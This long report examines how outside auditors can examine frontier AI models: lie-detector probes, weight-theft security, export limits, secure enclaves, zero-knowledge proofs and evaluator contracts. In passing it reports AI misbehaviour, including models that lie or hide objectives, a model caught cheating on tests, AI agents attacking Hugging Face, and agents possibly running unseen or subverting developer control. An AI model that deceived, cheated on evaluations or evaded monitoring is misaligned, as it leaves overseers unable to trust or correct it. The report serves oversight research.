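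A lie detector scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one inner layer of the model, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts alone. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. A company unwilling to open the whole model could offer auditors that one layer with little loss of accuracy.

The accuracy depended on knowing what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, more access to the model made the probe worse. Since an auditor can't choose how a model will lie, 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

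The experiments also did not include access to the full weights or retraining, so they can't show what either would add. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which one mattered.

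### Who might steal the weights?

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to secure model weights. It listed 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, and at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

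The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and an auditor in the room has many of the same opportunities as an employee. RAND notes that a spy can hide who they work for and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might pass material to a spy posing as a transparency campaigner. Auditors may be more likely than most employees to hold that view, which is a reason to train them to recognise such approaches.

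RAND sets out five levels of security. The third should stop insiders and organised criminals, though not the most capable states. At that level, nobody can simply open the weights file. RAND suggests three ways of working with it:

- Approved functions, such as sending text in and getting text back. The company has to check each function carefully, because one that returned a single weight could give away the whole model if someone called it often enough.
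- Any code the user likes, on a machine that limits how much data comes out.
- Any code and unlimited output, in a room with no network connection and no devices carried in or out.

The third option resembles the rooms courts already use for source code. An auditor would do best with a mix of the second and third that lets them run anything inside and send out a small, monitored stream of results.

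### The arithmetic of an export limit

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, but running the model takes far more equipment. It would take 25 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights.

RAND's example of an output limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 10 megabytes a day. At that rate, exporting 2 terabytes would take nearly 550 years.

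A clever thief could steal a smaller file, because models still work fairly well when each weight is compressed to half a byte. That cuts the file to 500 gigabytes. To allow for other ways of shrinking it, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the original, or at most 200 gigabytes here.

The export limit also has to cover all researchers combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 accounts. An attacker who took over all 50 accounts could export 50 gigabytes a month.

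| What the thief needs | At 10 MB a day in total | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|
| The full 2 TB | 200,000 days (548 years) | 40 months |
| 500 GB, compressed | 50,000 days (137 years) | 10 months |
| 200 GB, RAND's cautious assumption | 20,000 days (55 years) | 4 months |

RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model. The 50 quotas would allow 30 times that much. The limit of 10 megabytes a day keeps output under 4 gigabytes a year.

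An auditor could work within the stricter limit. Ten megabytes holds well over a million words of plain text, so any report would fit, but raw activations would be too large. If the model had 100 layers and each produced 16,000 two-byte numbers for every word or part of a word, the activations for three words would use up the day's allowance. The auditor would have to analyze them inside the room and take out only the results.

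None of this helps if someone walks out with a drive, so the room still needs searches and disabled ports.

### What fits in someone's head

A limit on data does little to protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these can be explained in a few sentences. Experts consulted for the report said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

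An auditor who examines the weights could unintentionally learn some of the methods that produced them, and the structure of the file may reveal the model's design. Outsiders can also infer part of a public model's design from its answers and response times, without entering the room.

Someone who steals a model can use it immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model they build. But the method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so the main danger is an auditor who later works for a rival developer. The natural remedy is a bar on such work, like the prosecution bars in patent cases.

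Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets so that few people know them all. An audit could do this by having one team test the model for dangerous abilities while another reads about how the company trained it. But both teams may miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares what they learned.

An auditor could also give away some of the model's value by taking out its answers. At 10 megabytes a day, six months of answers would come to 1.8 gigabytes, or roughly 300 million words, and someone could train a cheaper model to imitate them. This hardly matters if the public can already buy the same answers, but it would matter for an unreleased model.

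Casper and colleagues warn that even releasing certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone rule on the objections. A special master with the right training could make those rulings.

### Whose computers and whose tools?

The company will usually have to supply the computers, because few auditors own 25 suitable accelerators and moving the weights to a neutral data centre would create another copy to guard. A common method of retraining uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, or 200 accelerators instead of 25. Methods that train only a small added part of the model may need little more than the original 25, but they may also reveal less of what the model can do.

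A company that controls the machines can weaken an audit by limiting how much the auditor can use them. Suppose the auditor wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. This takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, because the upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the company allows 1,000 attempts a day, the test takes a month. The company should therefore commit in the agreement to a number of chips and hours before the audit starts.

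Software is harder to specify in advance. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights, so they don't fit any of its three restricted arrangements. Someone would have to adapt them or design the room to accommodate them.

Casper and colleagues recommend using the developer's own code to retrain the model, because finding the right settings can take weeks or months. But if the code's settings are poor, retraining could leave a dangerous ability hidden and make the model look safe. The auditor can guard against this by first using the same code to bring out a harmless ability that the company has suppressed in a test copy. If that fails, the settings are probably poor.

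Giving auditors a mock model and mock data would also save time in the room. They could write and correct their tests on these at their own office, then submit them to run on the real model. But they would have to hand their tests to the company in advance.

### Testing while the company watches

RAND wants companies to record every sensitive use of the weights and have staff read a sample of the inputs and outputs. This monitoring would catch someone stealing the weights, but it would also show the company how the auditor tests the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

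The California form for source code lets the code's holder watch an expert only to prevent copying. An audit could apply the same principle by dividing the monitoring between the company's security staff and a neutral custodian. The staff would see how much data left the room and get an alert if the pattern looked suspicious. The custodian would keep the full record and show it to the staff only after an alert.

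The auditor should also freeze the model version being tested before sending the first query, so that nobody can improve it unnoticed during the audit. The company may still work out some of the tests from the final report, so the auditor should save some tests for the next visit.

### Is it the model that people use?

A thorough inspection could still be useless if the auditor examined the wrong checkpoint. The slot-machine laboratories' solution also works for weights. In the room, the auditor computes a hash of the whole file, a fingerprint that is typically 64 characters long. The auditor can publish the hash because nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from it.

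Someone then has to compute the fingerprint again on the machines that serve customers. If the company's staff did this alone, they could report the old fingerprint without computing a new one. The auditor could instead choose machines at random and watch the calculation at short notice, or rely on proof from a secure enclave.

Honest companies will also produce mismatches, because they often compress a model to make it cheaper to run or split the file differently across their machines. Either change alters the fingerprint. Britain had the same trouble with Huawei's software until it could repeat the build. The auditor can repeat the company's conversion from the inspected weights and check that the result matches the deployed file. Compression may also change how the model behaves, so it is safer to rerun the most important tests on the compressed version.

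The fingerprint does not cover the company's instructions to the model, its filters or its choice of which model answers which customer, so each of these needs its own record. RAND recommends a similar method for security software, in which staff frequently compare the copies in use with a protected reference copy. It says companies could extend this method to the rest of the system.

### How long does a finding last?

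Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A changed fingerprint is an obvious trigger, but it doesn't show how much the model has changed, because a trivial update and a complete retraining both produce a new one. A sensible agreement would have the company rerun the auditor's automated tests in the room after every update, and call the auditor back if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. Brundage and colleagues would also start a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and review slower-changing matters, such as safety culture, at regular intervals.

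Some findings go out of date even if the weights stay the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how better prompts, and software that helps a model work through a task, can cheaply increase what an existing model can do. An auditor who concluded in March that a model could not carry out a complex cyberattack should therefore test it again in the autumn with the newest tools, even if its fingerprint has not changed.

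## Can an auditor get answers without seeing the secrets?

An auditor who tests a model on the company's machines usually has to let the company see the tests. But the test questions also need to stay secret, because a company that has them may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and a good score would then show little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

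If the auditor sends questions through the company's ordinary online service, the company receives them in plain text. It can promise not to keep them, but the auditor can't check whether it has deleted them. If the company hands over the weights instead, it risks losing control of the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

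In-camera review and clean teams put a trusted person between the two sides. Engineers have been trying to do that person's job with sealed hardware, software that reports only totals, and mathematical proofs.

### Two secrets in one sealed computer

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside bodies had used enclaves to test a Google model while both the testers and Google kept their secrets.

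The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. The two testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

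The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The auditor gathers questions and testing code.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. AVERI's test used a Google Cloud machine with a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other special power.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running.
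4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a mock version of its secret for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its code and secrets to the enclave.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out passages if the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whomever the two sides have chosen.

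Google loaded the uncompressed weights and its own software for running the model. AVERI loaded prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangerous subjects.

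AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged the answers. Specialised AI models normally do this judging, as MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains. Trask and colleagues give no score for Gemini and don't say how many questions AVERI asked, so their paper is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

### What the chip vouches for

The signed hash in step 3 is called remote attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The signed report also includes a number the user has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

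Attestation shows that a genuine chip is running one particular set of programs, identified by a hash. To learn what those programs do, the auditor needs their source code and a repeatable build, like the one Britain wanted from Huawei, to show that the source produces that hash.

The pilot fell short of this. The team decided that running Gemini with only open-source components would take too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, a limit it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also can't exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

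Google therefore owned the model, ran the computers and vouched for the enclave's integrity. An auditor who distrusted Google would still have had to take its word that the enclave was secure, even though the enclave was meant to remove the need for that trust. An independent verification service and reproducible builds would help a lot. Trask and colleagues say future work will revisit these weaknesses.

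Trusting the chip makers is harder to avoid. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a private chat system the group built with enclaves. It states the group's assumption as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after the heads of Nvidia and AMD. The demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's cloud service.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google loaded were the ones its customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests a way to link the audited weights to the ones in use. Its prototype ran benchmarks on the open model Llama 3.1 inside enclaves. The signed results would go into a public registry, where users could check that they were using a model that had passed.

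Running a test in an enclave adds less than 5 percent to the computing time, according to a 2023 Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The largest models' weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so testing them will also require clusters of linked enclaves, which remain future work.

### Counting conversations that nobody reads

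An auditor who wants to know how people use a model needs the company's records more than its weights. An aggregate query system searches those records and returns only totals.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without reading any of them.

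The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude read each conversation and answered the questions. Software then grouped similar answers, Claude described each group, and the system dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. The Stanford team learned, for example, that people had delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of its sample.

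Unlike the enclave, this arrangement protects only the company's side. Anthropic's staff helped word the questions, ran every query and checked every group description before release. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the contracts limited the company's review to user privacy, its confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its usage policies. The teams could otherwise publish what they liked, even if it embarrassed Anthropic.

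The company altered or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the groups, covering about 3 to 4 percent of conversations, because their descriptions revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Keeping this from the public is sensible, but a safety auditor would want to see those groups more than any others.

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the results. In two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credits, they could not identify any user. But they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

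Mistakes in the answers are harder to find than leaks. When asked what Claude did wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something, however small, unless the question allows the answer "nothing". Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations they could read themselves. But people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on the real data.

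METR could check its work in an earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), because it held the raw transcripts. It examined 100 random messages that its software had labelled as typed by one user and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule for sampling documents, that puts the error rate for that user below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but nobody could make the same check on the Claude conversations.

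Anthropic designed the tool, originally called Clio, to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. But an outside researcher who sees an alarming group of conversations can't read any of them. They would have to write a new question and wait for another review.

### Proving an answer without showing the work

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. To use one in an audit, the company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them. The company can then prove that a given computation on those weights produced a given result. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

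*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system that lets a company answer an auditor's questions without revealing its data or weights. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider then proposes a calculation, such as checking whether any training image closely resembles an artist's picture, and the company publishes the answer with a proof.

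A copyright audit of 1,020 training photographs of flowers cost $108. Another audit, which trained a film recommendation system twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a company might refuse to run some calculations, since an outsider could propose one that prints the training data. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to distort what the model learns.

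These models were tiny by current standards. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

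The figures below for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Sable and FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proved | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
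| ZkAudit, 2024 | One training step of a small image classifier on one image | 48–328 seconds | 9 kB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | One run of a 7-billion-parameter language model | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model | 93 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | A window of 1,024 tokens on a 400-billion-parameter model | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

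At FlashProve's rate, one H100 could process 30,000 test prompts of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) each in a little over three days, and the proofs would fill about 560 gigabytes. That would be feasible for an audit, but a company could hardly do it for every customer, because a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary use of the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

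By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also has to convert the model to a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In tests, that version's most likely next token differed from the original's 6.8 percent of the time on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. The proof therefore covers a model that is similar but not identical to the original, unless the company also serves the whole-number version to its customers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

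Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, and large models train on trillions.

### Compared with a human neutral

| Method | Does the company learn the questions? | What the auditor gets | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
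| Secure enclave | No | The model's answers | The chip makers, the software in the enclave and whoever verifies it |
| Aggregate queries | Yes | Descriptions and totals | The company's sample, its staff and the model that reads the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the company makes the proof | One result and a proof | The proof software, and that the committed model is the one in use |
| Human neutral | Only if the neutral or the rules reveal them | A finding | The neutral's honesty, skill and memory |

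The technical methods apply their rules without relying on anyone's discretion. A special master will remember what they read, and could grow friendly with the company's engineers or later take a job at a rival. An enclave destroys its keys when it shuts down, and neither side can negotiate an exception to its rules. It also lets an auditor test a model without adding another person who might leak the weights.

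Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that trusted third parties are rarely practical for audits, because they need access to the company's secrets, rare expertise and strong security, and there is often no candidate whom both sides trust. This seems too pessimistic, because courts regularly find such people for disputes between direct competitors, and a judge can choose one when the parties can't agree.

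The technical methods are much weaker when nobody knows what to ask. Nathaniel Adams found the function that discarded evidence in New York's DNA program because he could examine the source code. A valid zero-knowledge proof that the program had run exactly as written would not have revealed that function. An enclave could run a wider search, but the company has to approve the code for each new kind of test. And an auditor can't use an enclave to question an engineer about why a team abandoned a safety test halfway through.

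All three methods also depend on what the company supplies. Anthropic's pilot drew only on consumer accounts, so its totals exclude business customers and developers who build on Claude. In an enclave, a company could load a safer model than the one it sells. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could commit to a set of training data that omits the part it wanted to hide. ZkAudit's proof of training would catch that omission in a small model, but no comparable proof yet covers the full training of a frontier model.

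### As one layer of a legal order

A legal order could supply much of what these methods lack. It could require a fingerprint check to show that the tested weights are the ones customers use, and it could punish false statements about the data. The enclave would prevent leaks that a court can't undo, since no sanction can bring back stolen weights or make a company forget the auditor's questions.

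The pilots already combine the two. Google and AVERI needed legal agreements before anyone could load anything, and Anthropic's contracts restricted the grounds on which its staff could object to a study.

Suppose an auditor puts 5,000 secret questions to a model in an enclave. If the model never gives dangerous instructions, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.06 percent, and may not need to see anything else on that point. If it gives them 40 times, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for the company's test records and to question the people who ran the tests. That many failures would easily meet a threshold like the one *Zolin* set for private review.

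## What terms do AI companies now give outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators gain access to frontier AI companies through contracts, which usually aren't backed by a court order. Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely gave up the power to block publication of an evaluator's report, but they can still remove evidence from it and decide what the evaluator sees.

### Approval before publication

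Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that, as of November 2025, evaluators could use their results for non-commercial research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract defined confidential information very broadly. It included the outputs of any model that was not yet public on the planned publication date, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract itself, so evaluators needed permission even to disclose what they had agreed to.

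Some clauses were less restrictive. One excerpt exempted research results from confidentiality if they came from models already on general release, and ended confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. An evaluator under a legal order to disclose could comply, but had to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This requirement resembles the Trade Commission's rule on reporting subpoenas.

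OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted approval clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. Approval gives a company more power than redaction because the company can block a report that contains no secrets. Under a protective order, the holder of the confidential information can mark parts of an opposing expert's report as confidential, but it can't stop the expert from submitting the report to the court.

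OpenAI did let some evaluators see internal safety work under these contracts. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, the company retrained them to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. It spent several weeks showing outside reviewers, including METR, its methods and test records. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Evaluators can't force a company to follow their advice, but published reasons let other people judge the company's refusal.

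### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
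2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four and sent them a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

Under the third and fourth steps, a company could keep facts such as a number secret, but it couldn't rewrite METR's conclusions about the risk.

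The weak point was an exit clause that let a company leave the pilot for any reason before approving its disclosures, without anyone announcing that it had taken part. If six companies had started and the two with the most worrying results had left, the public would have read the same report about the same four companies. METR doesn't suggest that this happened, but because of the clause, outsiders can't rule it out.

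In a redaction statement at the start of the report, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR decided what counted as important and admits that this was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

METR is unusually frank about the pressure it was under. Because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions. An expert in a lawsuit has much less reason to avoid offending the opposing company, because they don't depend on it for future work.

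A later evaluation had weaker terms than the pilot. In June, a month after the report came out, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. In the approved summary, METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. A company with a veto can allow embarrassing findings to be published, but readers cannot tell which findings it would have blocked.

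### What "employee-like" access promises

The terms changed again after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company for a period under agreed terms.

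In September, Amodei proposed this for the whole industry and said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

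The term "employee-like" describes what evaluators can see but doesn't settle what they can publish, and an ordinary employee can publish almost nothing. It is also vague about access, since a company may keep a project secret from most of its own staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

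OpenAI soon published seven principles for assessors. One would give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a finding about the company's own conduct, such as a skipped test, it mostly protects the company's reputation.

Meanwhile, the companies were bargaining over what the pledges meant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take company methods to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded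 at one company from working at another at the same time.

A bar like that would have to apply to individuals. METR had agreements or plans with both companies that autumn, so barring whole organisations would have excluded one of the few evaluators that both were willing to admit. But a bar on individuals doesn't stop colleagues from talking to each other, so METR would also need an information barrier between its two teams.

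Another person told Reuters that a company's most valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's next report from Anthropic was a clear example of this overlap.

### Anthropic's terms, before and after October

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's internal safety reports since at least October 2025. Anthropic gave METR non-public material along with one of these, a February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published two versions of its review and recommended the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. The second covered the changes that Anthropic planned to make. Publishing both solves a common problem, because a company that corrects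 its report before the review appears can make the criticism look mistaken.

Some of Anthropic's older contracts nevertheless gave it final control over what outside reviewers published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They had read only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their terms were agreed before the company announced deeper access, and they expected different terms in future.

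In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

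Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. This is far below the 10 to 15 percent threshold for auditors in other fields. But Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business that leads the work, could depend on Anthropic far more.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on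 its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Having evaluators work on company equipment makes sense even when the company fully trusts them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with a few dozen staff will struggle to defend secrets that a foreign government wants, so those secrets are safer on the developer's machines.

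### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published the first large report from this arrangement on 5 November, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits. Anthropic announced employee-like access about nine weeks into the eleven-week study, so the report is only a partial test of that promise.

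METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

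This reason is legitimate and probably the company's real one, since a detailed account of how it doubled its pace of improvement would be very useful to competitors. But the company also has other reasons to prefer some details to others, and it decides what to cut itself, whereas a judge would at least ask it to justify each cut.

METR could partly make up for redactions in two ways. It could tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works much like the index that the court required in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, except that the inspector wrote it. This is an improvement because the inspector has less reason to be vague about what is missing. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing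 what they concealed.

The terms did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. For a companion review, the company shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company with the power to veto conclusions might well have objected to the second finding.

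Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their conclusions (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Readers could then judge the science themselves and would only have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying. Outside scientists could join the debate about safety standards, everyone could see which evaluators are too friendly to the companies, and companies could learn from one another's safety methods.

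The last benefit makes the argument hard to settle, because Cotra wants competitors to be able to copy what they read and Anthropic made its redactions to prevent that. They may both be right about different material. If a company finds a better way to monitor its AI agents, the world gains when rivals copy it, but a faster way to train models is the kind of secret that trade-secret law protects. A report on safeguards should therefore need fewer redactions than a report on research speed, which contains many such secrets. If it has just as many, the company will have a harder time justifying them.

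### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes of the four groups:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
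- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
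- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares the arrangement to contract work. The other three groups are closer to inspectors. If Apollo's six people all work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with roughly 28 for METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic. OpenAI was therefore admitting a larger team, but the dispute that followed was about how much the team could see.

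The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI has to approve each member of the assessment team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Unlike a holder under the California form, OpenAI doesn't have to justify rejecting an expert. The team will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

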